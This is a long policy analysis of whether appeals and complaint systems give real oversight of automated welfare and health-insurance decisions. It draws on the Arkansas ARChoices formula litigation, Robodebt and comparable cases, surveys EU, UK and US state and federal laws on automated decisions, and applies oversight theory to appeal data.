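ARChoices, a Medicaid program in Arkansas, pays for people to help disabled and older residents with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with a formula based on each person's answers to a standard assessment, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*. The department described the formula as objective, and it had an advantage over nurses, who might give similar people different hours.

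Seven people with severe physical disabilities sued in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours of help by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of a ruling in the case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would leave someone who had 40 hours a week with about 23.

People could also contest a cut individually, at a hearing before an official. One of the seven plaintiffs, Ledgerwood, did this and won, but the decision restored only Ledgerwood's hours, and the formula stayed in use. It isn't clear how many others asked for hearings. The seven plaintiffs were fewer than one in a thousand of the program's members, though members whose hours hadn't fallen had no reason to sue.

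Patients needed lawyers to find out how the formula worked. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs for free, found coding errors in the program, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy. A patient could not have found such an error from her own notice. In a separate suit over the cuts, a judge ordered the department to pay Legal Aid $8,007.30 for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*). Few people who qualify for Medicaid could pay that much to investigate a cut in their care.

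The first court order, in February 2017, protected only the seven plaintiffs. The state's supreme court upheld it that November. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula for anyone in the program. That order covered about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018), nearly all of whom had never sued.

But Griffen based the order on the department's failure to give the public proper notice before it adopted the formula, and did not rule that the formula gave people too little care. The department could therefore fix the legal problem without changing anyone's hours, and it quickly issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. A week after the first order, Griffen again told the department to stop, and ordered its lawyers to explain why he should not hold it in contempt of court (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge*, 2018). He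 later held it in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned that decision by five votes to two in 2019, ruling that the emergency rule had complied with his order (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

The state could not easily go back to relying on nurses. CMS, which oversees Medicaid, told the state that it had not approved any other method and would not accept one that relied on professional discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A court could order the state to stop using the formula, but that did not restore people's old assessments.

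The 2019 decision appears to be the last major ruling on Griffen's order. Legal Aid had by then won a hearing and two orders against the formula, but none of them established how many hours of care the program's members needed.

### Who stopped these systems, and who benefited

| Case | What produced the errors | What ended or changed it | What people who never complained received |
|---|---|---|---|
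| Robodebt | A rule that averaged annual income | Two court cases by recipients with legal aid lawyers, and the legal advice that followed | Refunds and canceled debts; compensation only if they registered |
| Michigan | Automatic findings of fraud | The agency stopped, then settled a federal lawsuit | A review of about 28,000 findings |
| Netherlands | A strict repayment rule, applied by staff | Lawyers, journalists, the Ombudsman and parliament, then a change by the court | A fairer rule after 2019; compensation through a claims process |
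| Arkansas | An assessment formula with coding errors | A lawsuit by seven people with legal aid lawyers | A ban on the formula, which an emergency rule soon got around |

Appeals by individuals did not end any of these systems. They did help in Australia, where the tribunal's rulings and an article by Carney prompted the government to seek outside legal advice in 2018. The draft advice was that averaging was unlawful, but the government did not have it completed or act on it, and Robodebt continued for another 15 months.

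Cases that put the whole method at risk helped most. The Australian government could not easily afford to lose a class action over hundreds of thousands of debts, though it could absorb losing them one at a time. Free legal help mattered for the same reason. A lawyer paid out of a single client's recovered benefit would have had no reason to spend months learning how a program worked, while a legal aid office could expect the answer to help its other clients.

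People who never complained got the most back where the agency could find the error in its own files. The Australian department knew whose income it had averaged, so it could refund them without asking for evidence. Michigan's agency had to re-examine its fraud findings, and the Dutch government had to ask parents what they had lost in the scandal. Insurance denials are more like the Michigan and Dutch cases. Even if a court ruled that UnitedHealth had let nH Predict replace its doctors' judgment, someone would still have to read each patient's records to learn who had needed more care.

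All four cases are known because somebody eventually succeeded in challenging the errors, so they can't show how often automated welfare systems go wrong or how often someone catches the errors. They probably overrepresent large mistakes that hit many people in the same way, since those attract lawyers and reporters. A faulty program that took $10 a month from 200 people might never have led to a lawsuit, and its agency could truthfully report that hardly anyone had appealed.

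## What do the laws on automated decisions require?

Most laws on automated decisions help a person only after she complains, while a few bind the insurer or agency whether or not anyone complains. The laws differ on whether the institution must tell people that it used software, who has to start a challenge, whether someone with the power to change the result must look at the case, and whether anyone must examine the decisions that nobody challenged.

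The legal requirements depend heavily on where a person lives and who pays for her care, and they are changing. California and Colorado have rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union postponed some of its rules in 2026.

### The European ban on fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it.

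When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the organization must let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, which matters for welfare because benefits usually rest on legislation. The organization must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic behind them.

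Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so decisions with real human involvement fall outside it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

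By the same logic, a forecast of a patient's recovery could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. But the case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the court did not rule on cases where the program and the reviewer are inside the same company.

The court also called Article 22 a prohibition, which an organization can break even if the person affected never invokes it. A data protection authority can therefore act against an unlawful system without waiting for a complaint, but it must first find out about the system.

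An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to an authority or court, which decides how much she can see.

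An explanation like that would have helped Liam, the invented Robodebt recipient, by showing him that the department had averaged his income, but he would still have had to ask for it. Few people would go to court over a €10 phone contract.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both interpret the proposal as an attempt to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change.

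White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, and that the final text depends on talks with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a law.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some systems in which a human makes the final decision. Article 14 requires companies that build "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. Organizations that use such a system must put trained people with real authority in charge of it, and must tell people when it makes or helps make decisions about them.

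The high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and AI that sets prices or assesses risk for life and health insurance. A private insurer's program for refusing claims is not obviously on the list.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who believes that a high-risk system's output has harmed her can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't give her a right to have the decision changed, so for that she has to use Article 22 of the GDPR or an ordinary appeal.

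These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which has already become law, postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that member states gave final approval in June. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as benefits and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

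It is less clear when Article 86 will apply. It is in a different chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk seem to be among the postponed parts. People may therefore be unable to use it before December 2027.

The Act also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging and the Arkansas care formula would probably have been exempt. The GDPR, an older privacy law, has no such exception and may therefore do more about simple programs than the Act does.

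### Britain's safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organizations to make fully automated decisions if they provide safeguards, replacing a near-ban. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

The organization must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the safeguards should still apply when an official signs whatever the computer produces.

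The person still has to ask for a human to review the decision. In the EU, an organization that makes a fully automated decision without a valid ground breaks the law. In Britain, the same decision is generally lawful, and if it is wrong, it stands until the person contests it or the organization notices the error.

### Medicare's rules on algorithms

When a Medicare Advantage plan expects to refuse care on medical grounds, Medicare requires a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise to review the request before the refusal instead of after it. Since January 2024, these plans have had to apply traditional Medicare's coverage rules and judge medical need from the individual patient's circumstances.

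CMS clarified in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help with a decision, but cannot end a patient's nursing care merely because a program predicted that she would be ready to leave. It has to reassess her condition. If Mrs. Kemp's plan stopped paying on day 16 only because of the forecast, it would break the rules even if she never appealed.

She would have trouble finding out, because the plan doesn't have to mention the forecast in its notice. CMS proposed further rules on AI in late 2024 but left them out of the final version it issued in April 2025.

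The CMS rule that makes insurers publish their denial rates, also from 2024, covers every denial, including those that nobody appeals. But it requires only percentages. KFF points out that an insurer that reports overturning 0 percent of appealed denials doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none. In July 2026 CMS told insurers that it expects them to publish the underlying numbers too, though it doesn't require this. It also said that figures hidden in a hard-to-reach part of a website don't count as public.

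A rule that CMS proposed in 2026 would make publishing these numbers compulsory and add figures for requests that remain denied after appeal. It would also extend publication to prescription drugs in most of these programs, but it would not separate the figures for nursing stays from those for scans or walkers.

Massachusetts has gone further with such data. In 2025 it ordered the insurers it regulates to report authorizations by type of service. It later banned prior authorization for many in-network services, including physical therapy. Insurers had already been approving some of these services at high rates. Patients no longer face authorization denials for the services covered by the ban, and none had to appeal to bring about the change.

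### California's physician law and its privacy rules

California has two relevant laws. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that the state regulates. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any software involved must use the patient's own history, not only data about groups.

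The law also requires insurers to review their software's performance and results periodically and to let regulators inspect it, even if no patient complains. Insurers must describe the software in their written policies, but they don't have to mention it in a denial letter. The law can't help Mrs. Kemp even if she lives in California, because federal rules override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage.

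*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's new privacy rules with Colorado's law. The California rules apply to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. A business must tell people in advance that it will use automated technology for a significant decision, then let them opt out or, with some exceptions, appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

The rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human judgment. It doesn't if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A doctor who signs a refusal in about a second would not count as such a reviewer. But the rules cover health care services, housing, jobs, education and lending, and don't list insurance or public benefits, so they will miss most of the denials that patients and benefit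 claimants face.

### Colorado's law, which mostly exempts health insurers

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to assess the risks of their systems and guard against discrimination, whether or not anyone complained. The replacement drops those duties and instead requires notices and gives individuals rights, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) by Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies. The firm calls the old duties burdensome.

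The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers technology that affects the outcome of an important decision, even if a person makes that decision. An organization can meet the advance notice requirement with a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against someone, the organization must explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days.

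The person can then ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not default to the software's answer. This is a stronger description of human review than most laws contain, but the organization has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable." People can also correct false data about themselves, though not predictions or scores. A patient could use this right to fix a wrong age in her file, but not to change a 16-day forecast.

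The state attorney general is writing the detailed rules. A draft from August 2026 would require the notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that the draft also called for reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible and able to work without the software's help. The attorney general's office revised the draft in October and must adopt final rules by January 1.

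Few of the patients in the American statistics will benefit from Colorado's law. It treats insurers as complying if they are subject to another Colorado statute, on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms. It also exempts most organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health plans. So a Coloradan whose insurer uses software to deny coverage for her surgery will usually gain no right to human review from this law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such technology.

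The law covers decisions about public benefits, but it excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. A state could argue that this exclusion applies to a program like Michigan's.

Enforcement may be weak as well. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who never receives the required notice can't sue over it. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber wants a firmer promise to do so, and at least a year to prepare after the final rules appear.

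A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. The AI company xAI challenged the old law in April 2026, and the court barred the attorney general from enforcing either that law or its replacement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

### AI in federal agencies

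In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office required federal agencies that use AI for high-impact purposes, such as deciding on benefits, to test it beforehand, keep monitoring it and train the staff who oversee it. Where appropriate, agencies must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, without making the process needlessly hard. Agencies had a year to comply and can waive some requirements.

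A 2024 memo had also instructed agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but the 2025 memo dropped that instruction.

The memo binds federal agencies and probably covers CMS's test of AI in traditional Medicare. It doesn't bind the state agencies that run Medicaid and unemployment insurance, where the Arkansas and Michigan errors happened.

### Why employer plans escape state law

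State laws like California's do not cover most workers who get health insurance through a job. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans. States can still regulate insurance, so a state can set rules for an insurer that sells a policy to an employer. But many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. ERISA does not let a state treat such an employer as an insurer.

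Two Californians could therefore have insurance cards from the same company and receive the same refusal, but state law would protect only the one whose plan isn't self-funded. KFF notes that self-funded plans cover most workers who have insurance through a private employer.

Federal rules give these workers some protection, but a worker has to appeal to get it. Someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate must then review the case afresh, and must consult a health professional if the case depends on medical judgment. The Commonwealth Fund points out that the rules on denials in employer plans date from 2000, long before insurers had today's software.

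### What outside reviewers cannot review

The federal rules also limit which private insurance disputes can go to outside review. It mainly covers disputes about medical judgment, such as whether a treatment is necessary or experimental, along with some surprise bills and retroactive policy cancellations. Most other disputes end with the insurer, unless the patient goes to court or a regulator steps in.

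Suppose a patient's policy covers 30 physical therapy visits a year, and the insurer's program counts a canceled visit as used, so it rejects the claim for her thirtieth visit. The mistake is easy to prove, but it involves no medical judgment, so an outside reviewer would probably turn her away. In Medicare Advantage, the independent reviewer can also consider mistakes that involve no medical judgment.

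Medical necessity accounts for about 5 percent of the reasons for denials in HealthCare.gov plans, or roughly 4.3 million denials a year. Even if every outside review that members requested in 2024 concerned one of these denials, members requested only about one review for every 720 of them.

The 5 percent figure may be too low, because insurers choose the category and the large "other" category could include some medical disputes. A patient's access to an outside reviewer can therefore depend on how the insurer classifies its refusal.

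### Rights people must use, and duties that apply anyway

The table leaves out exceptions.

| Law | Must people learn that software was used? | Who starts the challenge? | Must a human look at the case? | Must anyone examine unchallenged cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if fully automated | The person | On request | No, but regulators can investigate |
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, if high-risk | The person, for an explanation | Trained staff must oversee the system | The system, but not each case |
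| UK Act of 2025 | Yes, if fully automated | The person | On request | No |
| Medicare Advantage | No | The patient or doctor; later review by an outsider is automatic | Yes, before a medical refusal | Insurers publish rates; CMS audits samples |
| California physician law | Only in the insurer's policies | The patient or doctor | Yes, before a medical refusal | The software's results, periodically |
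| California privacy rules, 2027 | Yes | The person | On request, unless the business offers an opt-out | No |
| Colorado, 2027 | Yes | The person | On request, if commercially reasonable | No |
| Federal agency memo | No | The person | On request, where appropriate | The system, but not each case |

The European and Colorado laws require more disclosure to people about software, while Medicare's rules and California's physician law do more to ensure that a human reviews every medical refusal. A patient could benefit from both kinds of protection, since knowing about a software forecast would help her question the reviewer who relied on it.

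Because so few people appeal, it matters whether a law requires a clinician to decide or leaves patients to ask for a human review. If patients asked as often as Medicare Advantage members appealed in 2024, a human would look at 115 of every 1,000 denials. At the HealthCare.gov appeal rate, a human would look at about three. A law that requires a clinician to decide covers every refusal on medical grounds.

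But an insurer can formally meet such a duty without making its decisions much more accurate if its doctors sign refusals in batches, as Cigna's did. A patient who appeals at least brings new evidence and a reason to look for a mistake. A full second review of every refusal would also be expensive.

The duties that cover unchallenged cases mostly concern the system as a whole. They require an institution to test its software, monitor it or publish a rate. This could reveal that a program refuses too many people, and the institution might then fix it. None of the laws in the table clearly requires an institution to review its old files, find the people the program wrongly refused and pay them what they missed.

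## What must a complaint system do to count as oversight?

An appeal can get one person the care or money she is owed. It can also show someone in charge that a system makes mistakes, and put pressure on them to fix it. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) value the ability to contest automated decisions because they think it is fair to the individual and helps uncover errors that affect many people.

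Many appeals help only the person who files them. When Ledgerwood won a hearing in Arkansas, the state restored Ledgerwood's hours of home care but kept using the formula that had cut them. The hearing did not provide oversight, if oversight means that someone with power over an insurer or agency finds out where its decisions go wrong and makes it correct them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

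Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how Congress supervises federal agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress was supervising agencies mostly by a method other than investigating them. Many scholars had thought Congress had lost control because it rarely seemed to investigate.

They called the familiar method police-patrol oversight, in which Congress looks for violations itself by examining a sample of what an agency does. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress instead sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of breaking the rules and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives yearly budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of a fire alarm is Congress's 2014 investigation of veterans' hospitals,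 which followed news reports that patients had died while waiting for care.

Medicare Advantage has both kinds. Appeals are fire alarms, while the federal audit that sampled denials from 2019 was a patrol.

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols spend time on decisions that harmed nobody, and because they cover only a sample, they can miss violations that the victims would have reported. Alarms also cost Congress less, since citizens, interest groups and courts do most of the work. Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that officials who expect an alarm may also behave better in the first place.

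But these reasons are mainly about what suits Congress. A legislator can win votes by helping people who complain, and loses few over harm that nobody reports. So relying on complaints can make sense for the legislator even if most errors are never discovered.

Alarms also work best when the people affected know what the agency has done. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) contrasts organized groups, which have the expertise to judge an agency's proposal, with unorganized ones, which must first work to learn what the proposal would do. A hospital chain that handles thousands of denials is like the organized group, while Mrs. Kemp has only her own denial to learn from.

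Even a perfect complaint system would reveal only some kinds of mistake. Cameron and Gordon summarize an argument by the economist Prendergast that people complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit, but not when the official wrongly grants one. An overseer who relied on complaints alone would find no fault with an insurer that approved everything. This probably matters less in Medicare Advantage, where insurers have a financial reason to look for unnecessary care.

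### Five tests

An appeals system works as oversight to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. Enough errors come to light for an overseer to recognize every serious kind.
2. Complaints are most common where errors are most common.
3. When a reviewer finds an error, the institution changes the rule or program that caused it, as well as the one decision.
4. The reviewer does not work for the institution or depend on it.
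5. The correction comes before the harm is permanent.

An appeals system can pass the first test with very few appeals. If insurers wrongly denied 400,000 requests in a year and a random 1 percent of those errors came to light, the overseer would have 4,000 cases to study. The 2019 audit found only 30 wrongful refusals of authorization, enough to show that insurers were often applying criteria that are not in Medicare's rules. The other 396,000 patients in the example would still be without their care, but the overseer could make insurers fix the causes of the errors.

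The problem with using appeals as oversight is that the people who appeal are not a random sample of those who were wronged. A low appeal rate alone does not show that appeals fail as oversight.

### How complaints can point to the wrong group

Imagine that an insurer issues 1,000 denials to each of two groups of patients. Only wronged patients appeal, and all who appeal win.

| | Group A | Group B |
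|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 400 |
| Share of wronged patients who appeal | 30% | 5% |
| Errors the overseer sees | 60 | 20 |
| Errors the overseer does not see | 140 | 380 |

The overseer sees three times as many errors in group A as in group B, although group B actually has twice as many. The number of visible errors equals the number of actual errors multiplied by the share of wronged patients who appeal, so a large enough difference in appeal rates can hide any difference in errors. Group B would produce more successful appeals than group A only if more than 15 percent of its wronged patients appealed.

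The usual statistics would not reveal the problem. The overturn rate is 100 percent in both groups. The appeal rate is 6 percent in group A and 2 percent in group B, which might suggest that patients in group B are more satisfied. Group B's figures would be the same if the insurer had made only 20 errors there and all 20 patients had appealed.

Suppose the overseer now makes the insurer fix whatever caused half of group A's errors. That spares 100 patients a wrongful denial, which is worth doing. But group B still has 400 errors, which is now four times as many as group A instead of twice as many.

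The gap in appeals between rich and poor patients seems to be much smaller than sixfold. With a gap as small as Yaver's estimate implies, the group with fewer errors would file more complaints only if the two groups' numbers of errors differed by less than about a fifth. Other gaps are larger. CVS members, for example, appealed about 12 times as often as Kaiser members. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between patients who have help and patients who are confused or alone.

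### What city complaint lines show

To test whether complaints track problems, researchers need to know about problems that nobody reported. Few reports of fallen trees in a neighborhood could mean that few trees fell or that few residents reported them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to account for unreported problems in the phone lines and apps that people use to tell a city about fallen trees and broken pipes.

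Their method uses repeat calls. The first call proves that the tree is down. Any further calls before the city deals with it show how readily people in that neighborhood report fallen trees. Suppose that inspectors take ten days to reach each of ten fallen trees, and that 50 further calls come in over those 100 tree-days. That is one call per tree every two days, so a newly fallen tree there probably lies for about two days before anyone reports it. With only 25 further calls, the estimate would be four days.

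Liu and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and more than 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighborhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. The table gives their estimates of the average time before someone reported a street tree problem in two New York boroughs.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
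| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots damaging a sidewalk or sewer | 111 days | 221 days |

In New York, people reported problems with trees faster in neighborhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. They also reported faster in crowded neighborhoods, since more people walk past each tree, but crowding did not account for the other differences. Some of the demographic patterns differed in Chicago.

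Counting incidents alone would have been misleading, because the New York neighborhoods that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. Delays in reporting also added to delays in the city's response. Very dangerous tree problems typically went unrepaired for about two days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, partly because inspections and repairs, like reporting, were slower in Queens.

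The study also gives some support to fire-alarm oversight. People reported hazards more than three times as fast as illegal tree damage, so the most urgent problems were the most likely to be found quickly. Appeals may work the same way if patients are most likely to appeal when they are denied the care they need most.

Unlike a fallen tree, a denial is usually known only to the patient and her doctor. Liu and colleagues' method needs several people to report the same problem independently, so it cannot measure how many denials go unreported. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) is slightly more relevant because it studies complaints about heat and hot water inside New York apartment buildings. It compared buildings in similar physical condition and found that neighborhoods that complained less than expected differed from those that complained more in socioeconomic status, household type and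 language proficiency. This result depends on how well the researchers could predict which buildings had no heat, but it suggests that reporting is also unequal for problems inside people's homes.

### How three appeals systems do on the tests

The table applies the tests to Medicare Advantage, Marketplace plans and Robodebt.

| Test | Medicare Advantage | Marketplace plans | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
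| Errors come to light | Partly | Rarely | Yes, by 2017 |
| Complaints show where errors are | Doubtful | Doubtful | Hardly mattered |
| A finding changes the rule | Not required | Not required | No |
| The reviewer is independent | After the plan's own review | Only if the patient asks | Yes |
| The correction comes in time | Sometimes | Often not | No |

Medicare Advantage does best on independence, because plans must send the appeals they reject to an outside reviewer. But only about two of every 100 denials in 2024 reached the reviewer, and those were the ones the plans thought they could defend. Plans reversed the clearest mistakes themselves, and they report those to the government mostly as a total.

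Losing at outside review lowers a plan's quality rating, but the plan doesn't have to reconsider similar denials. Mrs. S had to appeal six termination notices during one nursing stay. Urgent appeals can be quick enough to help, although some patients still wait in hospital for ten days or more.

Marketplace plans do worse. Patients appeal very few denials, even allowing for the many that concern only paperwork, and hardly any reach an outside reviewer. Outside reviewers often overrule the insurers' own reviews, so those reviews must miss some mistakes. At the standard pace, the two reviews together can take 75 days before a patient gets her care.

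Robodebt failed for a different reason. The department had made the same mistake in every averaged debt, so it hardly mattered who complained, and one well-argued case was enough to expose the mistake. But the department applied each ruling only to the person who had won, so more appeals would have produced more refunds without necessarily ending the scheme.

Who appeals matters most when errors vary from case to case, as they do when an insurer judges whether a patient still needs nursing care. If one faulty rule causes all the errors, it matters more whether anyone can make the institution drop that rule.

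### Is recourse that depends on social capital oversight?

Unequal access to help leads to an argument that such appeals do not count as oversight at all:

1. To oversee automated decisions, someone with the power to change them has to learn where the errors are.
2. An overseer who relies on appeals learns only about errors that people appeal.
3. If appealing depends on social capital, people who have a helpful doctor, relative or lawyer report errors, and people without one mostly do not.
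4. The appeals then show who has help at least as much as they show where the errors are.
5. So recourse that depends on social capital is not oversight.

The evidence is weakest for the third step. Help clearly matters, but the evidence on appeals does not separate the effects of personal connections from those of income and health. That may not matter much for the argument, because appeals would mislead an overseer in the same way if they depended on income or health.

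The conclusion is also stronger than the earlier steps justify, because appealing depends only partly on social capital. Some people without connections do appeal, and some win. Four replies determine whether the rest of the argument holds.

#### A few appeals can deter

Bawn notes that the prospect of complaints alone may deter some misconduct, and a rule can work well even if people rarely have to enforce it. But deterrence depends on the size of the penalty and on whether the institution can guess who will appeal.

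Suppose that a wrongful denial saves an insurer $10,000 unless the patient gets it reversed, and that every reversal also brings a fine of $70,000. Using the appeal rates of groups A and B, the insurer's average results are:

| Patient wrongly denied | Expected saving | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| In group A | $7,000 | $21,000 |
| In group B | $9,500 | $3,500 |
| Group unknown to the insurer | $8,667 | $9,333 |

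If the insurer can't tell the groups apart, the fine makes wrongful denials unprofitable, and the few people who appeal protect everyone else. An insurer that can tell them apart has reason to take care only with group A, and the fine would have to exceed $190,000 to protect group B as well.

Actual penalties seem to be much smaller, so deterrence is probably weak in American health insurance.

#### Experts can appeal for everyone

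A patient does not need connections if someone else will bring the case, as legal aid lawyers did in Australia and Arkansas. This is a better reply than pointing to deterrence, because an expert can look for the cause of an error and ask a court to stop it for everyone.

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving groups a right to contest AI systems. A group could challenge a forecast used on thousands of patients without proving that it was wrong about each of them. Bawn writes that lawmakers can choose which groups to help by making it easier for them to complain.

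Still, representatives have their own interests. A hospital may fight harder for its own payment than for a patient's nursing stay. Cameron and Gordon argue that anyone who relies on alarms should consider the motives of those who raise them. Legal aid lawyers may have better motives, but they have little money and can't act until they hear about a problem. If they hear only from people who know how to find a lawyer, they will still miss those who don't.

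#### Partial oversight is still oversight

Few forms of oversight find every error, and it would be unfair to demand that of appeals. In the two-group example, the overseer learns of 80 real errors, and 80 patients get their care. An overseer who understood that the sample was lopsided could still use it, for example, to prove that a certain mistake exists, but not to measure how common it is.

But partial information can also be worse than none. Suppose the overseer can check 100 of the insurer's denials. Without complaints, it might check 50 from each group and expect to find 10 errors in group A and 20 in group B, or 30 in total. If it follows the complaints, it checks 75 denials from group A and 25 from group B, and expects to find 15 errors in A and 10 in B, or 25 in total.

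Appeals can add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents object to their children's low but correct grades. If human reviewers give in to some of these parents, the grades become less accurate overall. The essay concludes that a review should examine both the individual cases and how well the whole system performs.

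#### A right to be heard has its own value

A person may deserve a chance to answer a decision about her even if nobody else benefits. Mrs. Kemp has an interest in being heard when she says she cannot climb her stairs, even if her insurer learns nothing from it. This seems like a good reason to keep appeals that do nothing to improve a system.

Treating people with respect at a hearing doesn't make an appeal a form of oversight. And if respect is the point of a hearing, a hearing that the sickest patients can't manage fails by that standard too.

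These replies refute the claim that such appeals contribute nothing to oversight, but they don't show that appeals can be the main check on a system whose errors vary from person to person. An insurer that cites its appeals process as proof that its decisions are sound would also need evidence of how often it wrongly denies people who never appeal.

### Citron on why hearings fail

Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that welfare hearings lose much of their value once a computer makes the decision. People who get a poor explanation may not ask for a hearing, and those who do ask may face an official who assumes the computer is right. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so neither side could check it.

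An expert could explain the program to the hearing officer, but Citron thought the usual legal test would seldom allow for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the benefit of an extra safeguard against its cost. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out why a program cut someone's benefits by $2,000. The expense looks absurd for one case, but if the same flaw cut 1,000 people's benefits by the same amount, the answer is worth $2 million. A court that considers one claimant at a time may never count the other people's losses.

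Citron also pointed out that programmers can accidentally change a rule when they turn it into code. Hearings are poorly suited to finding such errors because the official may compare the claimant's facts with the written rule and never look at the code. Citron therefore wanted agencies to partly replace hearings with investigations into the quality of their own systems. *The Automated Administrative State*, a later article she co-wrote, argues more broadly that agencies should adopt automated tools only when they strengthen the reasons for trusting the agency with its powers.

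### Kaminski and Urban on keeping the individual's right

Later proposals in the United States have concentrated on testing and auditing systems. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that people should also have an individual right to contest decisions. They don't treat appeals as a substitute for checking the system, so evidence that few people appeal doesn't refute their view, though it does make the design of the right more important.

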